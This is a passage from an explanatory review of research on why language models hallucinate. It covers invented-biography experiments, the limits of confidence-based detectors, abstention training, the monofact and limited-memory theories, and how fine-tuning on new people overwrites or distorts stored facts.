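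By both measures, the model was less confident about held-out people than about trained ones. Its confidence therefore gives some indication of whether a person was in its training data. Zucchet and colleagues, who describe the analysis as preliminary, conclude that hallucinations about held-out people are detectable "to some extent". That extent is hard to judge from averages, because two groups can have different averages and still overlap a great deal. The averages also include every token of a value, even those that are easy to predict without knowing the person, such as the tokens after the first in "Erasmus university, Rotterdam". The gap on tokens that do require knowledge of the person may therefore be larger than the average suggests.

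### Would more people narrow the gap?

Zucchet and colleagues conjecture that the gap would shrink if a memory of the same size had to hold more people. They have in mind a linear memory, in which each name has a key, a list of numbers that serves as its address. Looking up a name returns a blend of all the stored values, each weighted by how closely its key resembles the key being looked up. A trained name matches its own key exactly, so its true value scores about 1, plus or minus small contributions from everyone else. A held-out name gets only the small contributions, but one value still scores highest.

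As the memory gets more crowded, held-out names become harder to tell from trained ones. In a rough calculation with random keys of 1,000 numbers and 100 possible majors, the top score for a held-out name is typically about 0.25 when the memory holds 1,000 people and about 0.8 when it holds 10,000, compared with 1 for a trained name.

They left this test to future work, but found that progressively increasing the population had little effect on the confidence measures, which gives the conjecture no early support. However, that check seems to have used a population that grew during training, rather than comparing memories filled to different levels. Some related evidence suggests that overlapping names cause problems. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the damage that new facts do to old ones mainly to overlap between the names, and little of it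 to the answers.

### When the surname gives a clue

In the experiments so far, the invented people's names are unrelated to their attributes. Real names are more informative, since a surname ending in "kov", for example, makes a Russian birthplace more likely. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, added such links to a set of 20,000 invented people with the same six kinds of attribute as bioS. They call the links spurious correlations, because a surname can make a birthplace more likely without determining it.

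A number ρ (the Greek letter rho), between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the link. With probability ρ, a person gets the value assigned to their surname. Otherwise, the script picks from all the values at random. At ρ = 0 the surname carries no information, and at ρ = 1 it settles the matter. The main experiment has three steps:

1. Train a GPT-2-style model from scratch on 10,000 of the people, with 50 differently worded texts about each and four passes through the data, or about 200 exposures per person.
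2. Fine-tune it on 30 questions and answers about each of 5,000 of these people.
3. Ask for the birthplaces of 2,000 trained people and of altered versions of them with different middle names. Then check whether a detector can tell the two groups of answers apart.

If Gracie Tessa Howell is in the training text, the test might also include a Gracie Yasmin Howell, who isn't. This is a demanding comparison because only their middle names differ, so any link between the surname and a birthplace applies to both.

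Wang and colleagues tried five detectors:

| Detector | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found the tokens of its own answer |
| Logit entropy | How widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens |
| Window entropy | The same spread, within a short window that moves along the answer |
| Attention score | A statistic computed from the model's attention heads |
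| Linear probe | A classifier trained to recognize hallucinations from the model's activations |

They scored each detector mainly by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen invention than to a randomly chosen answer about a person the model was trained on. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Some of the five detectors worked well at ρ = 0, which fits the confidence gap in Zucchet and colleagues' model. All five got worse as ρ increased, and by ρ = 0.9 most were of little use. The detectors also caught a smaller share of inventions when allowed to wrongly flag no more than 5% of the genuine answers. As ρ rose, the model increasingly gave people it had never seen the birthplace assigned to their surname.

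The altered middle names don't fully explain the failure, because the detectors also failed at high ρ when the unseen people were random instead of near-copies of people in the training data. Wang and colleagues found this when they continued training SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model, on ordinary web text mixed with biographies that another language model had rewritten in more natural prose.

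The wording of a question can also create a misleading link. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues paired one fixed question template more and more often with one kind of attribute, such as a person's profession. Without the link, perplexity alone separated inventions from facts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.0. As the link grew stronger, perplexity's performance collapsed, and most other detectors also got worse.

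### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also try to prevent invention by training a model to abstain. Wang and colleagues added questions about unseen people to the fine-tuning data, always with the answer "I don't know". For example, a question about Daniela Yasmin Marshall's academic discipline had this answer because no biography mentioned her. They then tested the model on 5,000 people from the training biographies who had not appeared in the fine-tuning questions and on 5,000 new unseen people. They drew the unseen people's names from the same distribution as the names in the biographies, so that the model couldn't learn to abstain whenever a name looked unusual.

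As ρ grew, the model abstained less often on unseen people and gave fewer correct answers about people it was trained on. Larger models did no better, and the decline was similar across models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

The model lost accuracy on trained people almost entirely because it abstained unnecessarily, and it gave hardly any wrong answers about them. This would be expected if it was answering mainly from the surname. Fine-tuning would then train it to answer questions about one Howell and respond "I don't know" about another while it barely distinguished the two, so it would answer some questions and decline others in both groups.

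Wang and colleagues also found that training a mid-sized model to abstain on questions about some attributes did not make it abstain on questions about others, even at ρ = 0. The model had learned to decline particular kinds of question about unfamiliar people, but not to decline generally when it had no information about someone.

Models sometimes abstain instead of inventing answers about things outside their training text. In *It's All Training* (2026), a model trained entirely on synthetic text abstained on 67% of the entities the researchers had held out. But that figure doesn't show how the model would do on unfamiliar entities whose names strongly suggest an answer.

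### Why a correlated guess is as confident as a memory

Next-token training rewards a model for using any clue that improves its predictions, and a surname can be a strong clue to birthplace. With 100 possible birthplaces and ρ = 0.9, a person has the birthplace linked to their surname with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/100, or 90.1%. An ideal model that has learned this rule but nothing about individuals will give that birthplace a probability of 90.1% for anyone with the surname.

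If held-out people follow the same rule, the model's guess from the surname will be right 90.1% of the time. The model is then *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match how often its answers are true. The no-knowledge baseline is 0.78 nats for someone who can see the surname and 4.61 for someone who can't. So a confident answer about a held-out person isn't necessarily overconfident. It is still an invention, because the model has no information about that person beyond the surname. For about one person in ten, the confident answer will be wrong.

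The rule also changes what the model gains by storing facts about the people in its training text:

| ρ | Probability of the birthplace linked to the surname | Loss saved by storing the birthplace of someone who fits the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.61 nats |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 0.68 nats |
| 0.9 | 90.1% | 0.10 nats |

At ρ = 0.9, memorizing a person's birthplace helps a model little if the person fits the rule, but saves 6.9 nats if the person breaks it. The model may therefore store the exceptions and use the surname to predict everyone else's birthplace.

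This complicates the detection results. Wang and colleagues label answers by whether the person was in the training text, but at high ρ many correct answers about trained people may also be guesses from the surname. A detector that can't distinguish these from guesses about unseen people may not be missing anything, because the model may have produced both in the same way. A sharper test would use only the trained people who break the surname rule. The model must have stored their birthplaces to give them correctly, so a detector that couldn't tell these answers from guesses about unseen people would have missed real memories.

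Wang and colleagues also explain the problem with a simplified mathematical model. It predicts +1 or −1 for each point in a space with two kinds of region. In the correlation region, a point's position predicts its label 99% of the time. In the noisy region, labels are random, so the model can get them right only by memorizing each point. The size of the output, |f(x)|, serves as the confidence, and a detector flags every answer with confidence below a fixed threshold as a hallucination.

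They consider a kernel method, a standard technique that predicts from similarity to the training points, when it memorizes all its training data and also generalizes well. They prove that as the training set grows, its output on unseen points in the noisy region approaches 0, so the detector catches these guesses. On unseen points in the correlation region, its output approaches 0.98 in magnitude (the difference between 99% and 1%), so any threshold below 0.98 lets the guesses through.

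Changing the method to avoid this brings other problems. A version that smooths over individual training points learns the correlation but loses the memorized facts, so it isn't confident even about training points in the noisy region. A version that treats every point as unrelated to its neighbors memorizes the facts and is easy to check for hallucinations, but it can't learn general patterns. A useful language model has to both memorize facts and learn general patterns, so Wang and colleagues consider the conflict a fundamental problem for detecting hallucinations by confidence.

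The proof applies to very wide neural networks under idealized conditions, and only to detectors that use the output's confidence. A model could still have some other internal sign that a full name appeared in its training data. The linear probe looked for such a sign, so its failure is in some ways more informative than the proof. But the probe was a simple classifier, and it shared the labeling problem described above.

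### Associations in existing models

Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in four existing models, including GPT-5, using SimpleQA, a public set of short factual questions. Nobody can set ρ for real text, so they estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia, dividing the number of articles that mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer by the number that mention either. As this ratio rose, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more consistently over ten attempts. For the two smaller models, whose probabilities and activations were accessible, detection got steadily worse, and most detectors were barely better than chance in the group with the strongest associations.

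One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but a model named the Association for Computing Machinery. On the Wikipedia measure, the phrase "computer scientist" is about eight times as strongly associated with the wrong answer as with the right one. Wang and colleagues think the model had very probably seen the correct fact in training. The error was a misrecall if the model had also stored that fact and the more common association overrode it, or an invention if the model had never stored it. The association explains the wrong answer equally well in both cases.

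These associations are more specific than a preference for famous names. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to pick the correct scientist from two options. All the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. One version of Claude erred in 17.4% of those cases and 34.2% of the others. The paper attributes the errors to links between people and particular institutions, awards or fields.

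Abstention training on existing models shows a split similar to the one in the surname experiment. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that draw on associations with the subject of the question from those that don't. After training on 1,000 examples without such associations, a Llama model declined to answer 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those with associations. Even after training on examples with associations, the model declined only 33% of new ones. The paper attributes this to the activations behind these errors, which differ from subject to subject and so leave no common pattern for the model to learn.

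### When low confidence marks an invention

Low confidence is a good sign of invention when the name and the question give no clue to the answer and the model has learned the facts in its training text well. Both conditions held in Wang and colleagues' models at ρ = 0, where the surname was uninformative and each person had about 200 exposures.

If the first condition fails, the model can give an invented answer with high confidence. If the second fails, it can have low confidence in a fact it has partly stored. Contradictory training text, such as the text about some of the people in SynWikiBio, can also cause low confidence in stored facts.

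Experimenters can test whether a model is guessing from part of a name by changing the rest of it. Suppose a model has 90% confidence in a birthplace for Gracie Tessa Howell. If its confidence in that birthplace is just as high for several unseen Howells with other first and middle names, the confidence comes from the surname. If its confidence drops sharply for the others, the model has probably stored something about Gracie.

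The attribute in question also matters. Birthplaces, employers and professional honors are strongly associated with other facts a model may have stored about a person, so a confident answer is weak evidence that the model has stored the attribute itself. The day and month of a birthday have almost no such associations, so confidence about them is better evidence of a memory.

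## Why does a model guess instead of declining?

A model trained only on biographies has never seen a writer stop mid-sentence to admit not knowing a fact. In its training text, a date always follows "was born on", so it learns to give a date after any name, including one it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala (2024) make the same point about ordinary text in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. If the training data contains no retractions like "actually never mind, I have no idea", a model will give them little probability.

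This explains why a model answers, but not how many of its answers must be false, or why false answers survive training that teaches it to decline. Two mathematical theories address these questions, one starting from facts that are rare in the training text and the other from a model's limited memory for facts.

### Facts seen only once

Suppose a training text consists of ten sentences, each giving one invented person's birth date. Three are about Anya Briar Forger, two about Hunter Bennett Kenny, two about James Frida Zhu, and one each about three other people. A fact that appears exactly once is a *monofact*, and the *monofact rate* is the share of observations that are monofacts. Here it is 3/10, or 30%, because it is a share of the ten sentences rather than of the six people.

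The monofact rate estimates how much the training text is missing. If we remove one of the ten sentences at random, its fact will be missing from the other nine only if the sentence was one of the three monofacts, which happens 30% of the time. We can treat the removed sentence as a new one from the same source, so about 30% of new sentences should state facts that the text doesn't contain. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Training on the same ten sentences again doesn't change the estimate, because a second pass adds no information about what the sample missed.

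Kalai and Vempala use calibration to connect this estimate to false statements. They call a model calibrated if, among all the statements to which it gives the same probability, that probability equals the average rate at which they occur in real text. If 30% of real sentences state facts that are absent from the training data, about 30% of a calibrated model's output will also be statements absent from that data. The model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and each person in bioS has one true birth date and 67,199 possible false ones, so nearly all of that 30% will be false.

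Their bound says that the rate of false statements is at least the monofact rate minus the model's miscalibration, minus two terms that are usually small:

False statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here n is the number of observations and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The quantity e^(−s) is the largest possible ratio of true statements to plausible false ones.

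With δ at 1%, the last term is about 6.2/√n. For ten sentences this is nearly 200 percentage points, so the example is too small to guarantee anything. For 10,000 observations it is about 6 points, and for a million about 0.6. The other term is 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones, which comes to 0.4 points for birth dates. For majors, with only 99 wrong values for each right one, it comes to about 300 points, so the theorem doesn't show that a model must invent majors, though it still may.

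A model can avoid false statements by repeating its training text. In the example, though, it would then give no probability to the unseen facts that make up 30% of real sentences, so its miscalibration would be at least 30% and the bound would fall to zero. Kalai and Vempala say that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. They also show that the bound can't be much stronger. A procedure that picks remembered facts 70% of the time and random unseen statements 30% of the time would be nearly calibrated, and at most 30% of its output would be false.

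The bound covers only some kinds of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine posts about what someone ate for lunch and where. Half of these facts might appear only once, so a calibrated model would get about half of such statements wrong. Titles of books and articles usually appear in several places, so rarity does little to explain why models invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references may instead come from limited model capacity.

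### Does the bound apply to real questions?

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text is true, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Invented biographies can nearly meet the last condition, because a script picks the values at random. The surname clues in Wang and colleagues' experiments would violate this condition, because they make one unseen birthplace much more likely than the others.

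Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that this condition leaves almost no room for a model to say something both new and true. In science, some untested claims are more plausible than others. The researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects, then counted how often the output matched results from after the models' training cutoff. Models trained on data with more monofacts made more of these discoveries. When a subject has patterns a model can use, the same tendency to go beyond the training text can therefore produce true statements as well as false ones. A random birth date has no such patterns, so the objection limits where the theory applies but doesn't weaken it for invented people.

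The bound also applies to text that a model writes without a prompt, whereas people usually ask about someone in particular, so the monofact rate doesn't directly predict how often a model will answer questions about Anya wrongly. Kalai and Vempala expect, plausibly, that false statements will be even more common when prompts differ from the training text.

The evidence on calibration is also weak. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam and found it well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later training. Kalai and Vempala read this as support for their account, in which developers can reduce false statements by giving up some calibration. But the exam measured confidence in answer options, not the probabilities of whole statements, which are very hard to measure in a real model because it can word the same fact in many ways.

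### Tests that reward guessing

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the theory beyond rare facts by relating writing true statements to the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. The rate of false output is at least twice the error rate on that task, minus terms for calibration. If the judgments implied by a model's probabilities were wrong 10% of the time, the minimum rate of false output would be 20% before those subtractions. The earlier bound for arbitrary facts is a special case, because nobody can judge whether a random birth date is correct without having seen it.

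Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of gaining a point and nothing to lose, so developers who train models to do well on such tests will favor guessing. Kalai and colleagues want the makers of established tests to change their scoring, since adding a few new tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

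In a talk on the paper by Kalai and colleagues, Vempala proposed giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs k points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k):

| Cost of a wrong answer | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% |
| 1 point | 50% |
| 3 points | 75% |
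| 9 points | 90% |

This scoring would discourage random guesses about birthdays. It would do less to discourage guessing a birthplace from a surname, because a model that is right 90.1% of the time would still gain by answering, even if each mistake lost it nine points.

Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical", so the argument about incentives has no controlled test of its own. It fits Kim and colleagues' finding that most confabulations disappeared when they invited models to say "I don't know". However, a similar invitation didn't stop DeepSeek from guessing Kalai's birthday.

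### Changing the monofact rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound by building training sets with different monofact rates. *PNAS* published the paper in February 2026 and lists Kalai and Vempala as the study's reviewers. Miao and Kearns also thank both for discussions. The reviewers were well placed to check the mathematics, but the study tests their own theory, so an independent replication would be valuable.

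Miao and Kearns controlled how often each fact appeared by copying it a random number of times and then sampling from the enlarged collection. They drew the number of copies from a Pareto distribution, in which most facts get few copies and a handful get very many. The chance that a fact gets more than x copies is x^(−γ), where γ is the distribution's shape parameter. At γ = 1, about 10% of facts have more than ten copies, and at γ = 2 only about 1% do. Raising γ therefore raises the monofact rate. They also tried Gaussian and Poisson distributions, but these kept the counts too close to the average to produce a wide range of rates.

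They first trained bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it, on 10,000 records of real films. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. A bigram model can make an error wherever two records share an item. For example, after the name of a director with two films, it may continue with the genre and year of the wrong film. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

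The bound allows false output to rise more slowly than the monofact rate, because miscalibration also rose and the formula subtracts it. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably between models and data sets, so they treat the formula as a guide to the direction of change. Their results support that direction but don't show that someone could calculate the rate of false statements by counting the monofacts in a training text.

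They then fine-tuned four existing models on 10,000 invented biographies, with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Each biography gave a name and six other attributes, and a script wrote it from one of four templates. Miao and Kearns measured two kinds of error:

- **Free generation:** The model writes biographical statements without being asked about anyone in particular. The *hallucination rate* is the share of these statements that are false. It counts a wrong employer for a real member of the data set and a biography of someone who isn't in it, but not facts the model never mentions. A model that repeated one true biography forever would score a perfect 0%.
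- **Prompted recall:** The model gets the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "'s birthday is", and the experimenters check its most likely completion. The *inaccuracy* is the share of wrong completions. It counts every failure to give the right value, including facts the model would have avoided when writing freely.

Neither measure separates misrecall from invention. Miao and Kearns report that data with fewer monofacts led to less false output, better recall and faster learning. The bound covers only false output. We would expect better recall and faster learning if more exposures help a model store facts.

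### Repeating a few examples

If calibration forces a model to make false statements, deliberately making it less calibrated might reduce them. Miao and Kearns tested this on T5-Small, a model Google released in 2019, which they trained on data with a monofact rate of 27.65%. Late in training, they repeated a random 5% of the examples so that each had ten times its normal weight. False statements in free generation fell by roughly 40%, while miscalibration rose.

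False statements probably fell because the model wrote more about the people it had seen most. Giving 5% of the examples ten times their weight raises their share of training from 5% to about 34%. If the model's free output matched these proportions and contained no errors about the repeated people, this change of subject alone would reduce false statements by about a third. Miao and Kearns similarly explain that repetition moves probability toward facts the model has learned with high confidence. They also warn that the model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

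The method does little for someone asking a question, judging by prompted recall, in which the experimenter chooses the subject. After the repetition began, the model's inaccuracy dipped slightly and then settled at about its earlier level, whereas without the repetition it continued to fall. Miao and Kearns conclude from the return to the earlier level that the method doesn't harm accuracy, but the repetition kept the model from gaining some recall. The model also didn't learn to decline questions about the people it knew less well.

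The effect depended on the kind of model and the timing. Late repetition also reduced false output in T5-Large, but increased it in two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. The GPT-2 models improved by 8% to 10% when the repetition came at the start of training instead, and repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models. Following the paper's advice to repeat examples in the final stage would therefore increase false output in models like GPT-2. Miscalibration lowers the guaranteed minimum of false statements, but these results also show that a badly calibrated model can still produce more of them.

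Miao and Kearns state that repetition significantly reduced hallucination in six of eight configurations. But the significance test they describe compares miscalibration before and after repetition, so it shows that the probabilities shifted, not that false output fell. They picked the repeated examples at random and suggest that repeating only monofacts might work better, but they haven't tested this.

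Miao and Kearns's findings give a reason to reconsider deduplication, the common practice of removing repeated passages from training text, because it can turn a fact that appeared several times into a monofact. But developers remove duplicates so that models generalize better, and Miao and Kearns leave open whether repetition would harm tasks such as arithmetic, where a model has to learn a rule.

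### When memory is too small to reject false statements

A model might give false answers even if its training text contained every true fact. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, treat a model as a test of whether a statement was in its training set. They make what they call a closed-world assumption, counting every other statement as false. This leaves no unseen truths for the model to guess at, and it could in principle reject everything it hadn't been taught.

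The memory needed to tell taught statements from all the others prevents this. A tester for birth dates in bioS, for example, could store each person's full date, which takes 16 bits. It could instead divide the 67,200 possible dates into 100 equal groups and store only each person's group number, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. When someone proposes a date for Anya, the tester accepts it if it is in her group. It always accepts her true birthday, but it also accepts 1% of the false dates.

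Guo and Li prove that no tester can do better than this when true statements are a tiny fraction of all plausible ones. For each fact, it needs at least this many bits of memory:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

Here x is the confidence score that the tester gives a statement, P is how often facts from the training set receive each score, and Q is how often false statements do. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. If the tester accepts every fact and 1% of false statements, the sum has a single term, 1 × log₂(1/0.01), which is 6.6 bits. A fact treated like any other statement would have only a 1% chance of acceptance, so the tester needs 6.6 bits to make sure that it passes.

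Each extra bit halves the share of false statements accepted:

| Memory per fact | False statements accepted | Wrong birth dates accepted per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 50% | About 33,600 |
| 3 bits | 12.5% | About 8,400 |
| 6.6 bits | 1% | About 670 |
| 7.6 bits | 0.5% | About 340 |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | About 66 |

A tester that rejects 99% of false birth dates still leaves hundreds of possible dates for each person. Similarly, a model that has stored only the month of Anya's birthday can't name the day.

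A tester can save memory by rejecting some true facts. If it may reject 10% of them, accepting only 1% of false statements takes about 5.5 bits per fact instead of 6.6. But the memory needed to accept no false statements grows without limit as the number of possible false statements does, even if the tester recognizes only a small share of the facts. Unless a model also gains memory, a stricter threshold for answering therefore makes it accept fewer false statements but reject more true facts.

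Standard training penalizes a model by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct judgment. Guo and Li show that under this penalty, the best use of limited memory is to give all facts the same high confidence, some false statements exactly that confidence, and the rest zero, rather than to express doubt. With three bits per fact, for example, a model might be 90% confident of every fact and equally confident of one false statement in eight. No confidence threshold could separate those false statements from the facts. Unlike the confident errors from surname clues in Wang and colleagues' work, these errors don't require any pattern in the data.

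### Random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the prediction using 15,145 random strings of 15 letters as facts. They trained small transformers with about 8,800, 15,100 and 33,100 parameters to give these strings high scores and other random strings low ones. Each training step used all the facts and an equal number of new false strings.

As predicted, some false strings received the same high scores as the facts. The scores matched most closely when training put enough weight on recognizing facts to concentrate the facts' scores. With less weight, the scores of both groups spread out, which Guo and Li attribute to the design of the network. The KL divergence between the two groups' scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the errors the models made. By this measure, the models stored close to 2 bits per parameter, in line with Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity estimate.

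When Guo and Li trained models with more weight on recognizing facts, the models missed fewer facts but accepted many more false strings. They therefore recommend that developers put more emphasis on rejecting false statements.

In a second experiment, Guo and Li used low-rank fine-tuning on Qwen3.5-2B, an existing model with 2 billion parameters. They taught it either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic opening digits and a correct check digit, so the model couldn't reject them by their form. Some may have belonged to real books outside the 10,000, but they still counted as false under the closed-world assumption.

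Across 12 runs, the KL divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Pretraining helped the model learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off, and real ISBNs followed the same pattern as random numbers. In one run with ISBNs, the model stored about 3.4 bits per number. Even if it had used those bits perfectly to recognize every taught ISBN, it would have accepted about 9% of the false ones.

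### Rare facts or limited memory?

The two theories explain false statements under different conditions:

| | Rare facts (Kalai and Vempala) | Limited memory (Guo and Li) |
|---|---|---|
| True facts missing from the training text | Required | Not required |
| Calibration | Required | Not required |
| Limited memory | Not required | Required |
| What the model does | Writes statements freely | Judges statements it is given |
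| How to reduce false statements | Give up some calibration, or use text in which facts recur | Use more memory for the facts, or reject more true ones |

Both pairs of researchers also recommend letting a model consult an outside database. The database supplies memory that the weights lack, and it helps even if it contains only facts from the training text.

Guo and Li argue that the memory theory can apply even to modern models with billions of parameters, because what matters is the memory used for a particular set of facts, which can be far smaller than the parameter count suggests. Training methods that discourage memorization reduce it, and general patterns such as grammar take up room first, as in Gu and colleagues' experiments with biographies mixed into web text. Guo and Li also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles, in which a 253-million-parameter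 model reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times.

The reply also makes the theory harder to test, because someone could attribute any false answer to a small memory budget after the fact. The fine-tuning runs partly avoid this problem by estimating the budget from the scores. But those models learned to score statements from examples that included false ones, whereas an ordinary language model learns to write and rarely gets such examples. Guo and Li point out that any yes-or-no rule based on a model's probabilities faces the same trade-off. Even so, how often a model writes a false statement depends on which of the acceptable statements it writes.

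A simple explanation for the model's answers about held-out people in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment is that nothing in its training rewarded declining. Limited memory is a poor explanation, because the profiles needed only about 5% of the model's capacity. To decline 99% of questions about people it hadn't seen, a model would have to recognize the names it had seen, which takes about 6.6 bits per name. That is a seventh of the 46.6 bits in a bioS profile, so a model with room for the profiles should also have room to recognize the names.

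Experimenters could use invented people to test the theory of limited memory against the theory of rare facts. If the training text included several separate biographies of everyone in the invented world, it would contain every true fact and the monofact rate would be zero. False statements by small models but not large ones would then point to limited memory. The experimenters could also keep the large model and cut many people back to one biography. Any new false statements in its free output would be better evidence for the theory of rare facts, provided that tests showed the model had stored those single biographies.

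## What happens when new people are taught after pretraining?

Developers usually fine-tune a model after pretraining, and the fine-tuning text may contain facts that were not in the pretraining data. This can cause two problems. Suppose a model has learned that Anya Briar Forger works for Meta Platforms, and developers then fine-tune it on questions and answers about a thousand new people. The fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to name Anya's employer, even though none of the questions are about her. It may also teach the model to name an employer for anyone, because the model was trained to give employers for people who were not in its pretraining data.

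Experimenters can tell these problems apart by choosing whom they ask about. New errors about people from the pretraining text suggest damage, while specific answers about held-out people suggest guessing. Damage causes misrecall if the facts are still in the weights and invention if fine-tuning has erased them, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error the damage has caused.

### Overwriting the people learned first

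Zucchet and colleagues took their default model, which had learned about 64,000 invented people, and continued training it on biographies of new ones, written in the same form. The model's accuracy on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people. With longer training, the model began to learn about the new people.

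The start was slow partly because the model was overconfident about held-out people and had to unlearn its wrong values for the new names before it could learn the right ones. Meanwhile, its knowledge of the original people got worse. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on several groups of people in turn, it learned later groups more easily but forgot old groups much faster than it learned new ones.

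A common remedy is *replay*, mixing some of the old training text into the new. Replay didn't prevent the early collapse, but it reduced the final loss of accuracy and helped the model recover. The replayed biographies stated the old facts again, so the recovery doesn't show that those facts had survived. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran, 2023), an earlier study of real facts, similarly reduced the harm from fine-tuning by mixing in the model's pretraining task and combining models.

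Further training on people the model has already seen doesn't cause this collapse. In Zucchet and colleagues' run with "celebrities", fine-tuning on the 120,000 other people raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%. The damage in the other runs therefore comes from training on new people, not from more training alone.

New people could interfere with either the attention that carries information from the name or the feed-forward layers that store the facts. Zucchet and colleagues measured the attention patterns while fine-tuning a model on 4,000 new people and found that they hardly changed. They then built a much simpler network with no attention at all:

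1. Represent each "name" and each "fact" by a random list of 64 numbers.
2. Train a network with one hidden layer of 256 units to match 8,192 names to 30 possible facts.
3. Continue training it on new names for 4,000 steps, with or without replay of the old ones.

This network also lost old pairs quickly, learned new ones more slowly and benefited only partly from replay, so a memory can show these effects without any change in attention. This is probably because each hidden unit helps store many pairs, so adjusting a unit for a new name also changes the output for old names that use it. Together with the stable attention patterns, the experiment makes overwriting the best explanation for the language model's failure, but it doesn't prove that this is the cause.

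The average loss on the original people rose close to the no-knowledge baseline, but the model still gave some of their attributes correctly. In some runs, performance on the original people improved after the initial drop without any replay, so part of what seemed lost was still in the weights. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues' experiment, in which brief retraining on half of the original people restored the answers about the other half. Many errors soon after fine-tuning are therefore probably misrecalls, although Zucchet and colleagues' measurements don't show how many.

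### Learning to guess about unfamiliar subjects

Researchers suspected before these experiments that fine-tuning could teach models to invent facts. Suppose the fine-tuning data includes the question "When was John Estes born?" with the answer "1987", but the model has never read about him. It can't recall the year, but it can reduce its training loss by learning to answer such questions with a plausible year. It may then do the same for any other unfamiliar person.

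Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this idea with real questions and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They couldn't inspect what the model had learned in pretraining, so they estimated it. For trivia questions, they sampled 12 answers to each and counted the wrong ones. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to the right option. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different answers to the unfamiliar questions.

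In one multiple-choice run, Kang and colleagues spread the answers to unfamiliar training questions evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they made half the answers B and half C. On new unfamiliar questions, the first model spread its probability over all four letters, while the second divided it between B and C. Both still favored the right letter on familiar questions. The models had learned a default answer for unfamiliar questions.

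The trivia runs show how to change this default:

| Answers in the fine-tuning data | Behavior on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | Mostly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, given to random questions | No more "I don't know" than on familiar questions |

Kang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, giving 2 points for a right answer and taking away 3 for a wrong one. Models guessed on unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" also lost 3 points, but increasingly declined to answer when it scored 0. With a score of 0 for "I don't know", guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 60%. The experiment supports the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models guess because the scoring rewards it.

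These experiments provide the most direct evidence about invention among the fine-tuning experiments with real questions, because they measure what a model does when it seems to know nothing. But some of the wrong answers may be misremembered rather than invented, because the model may have stored facts that the prompts failed to bring out.

### Unfamiliar training facts and known answers

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked whether learning new facts makes a model worse at recalling old ones. They used questions based on Wikidata, a public database, after deciding against invented facts, which they worried might behave differently from real ones. To estimate which answers Google's PaLM 2-S could already give, they tried each question with ten different prompts, taking the model's top answer and 16 random samples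 each time. This produced 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in all. They called a fact "unknown" if every answer was wrong and "highly known" if the top answer was always right, with two levels in between.

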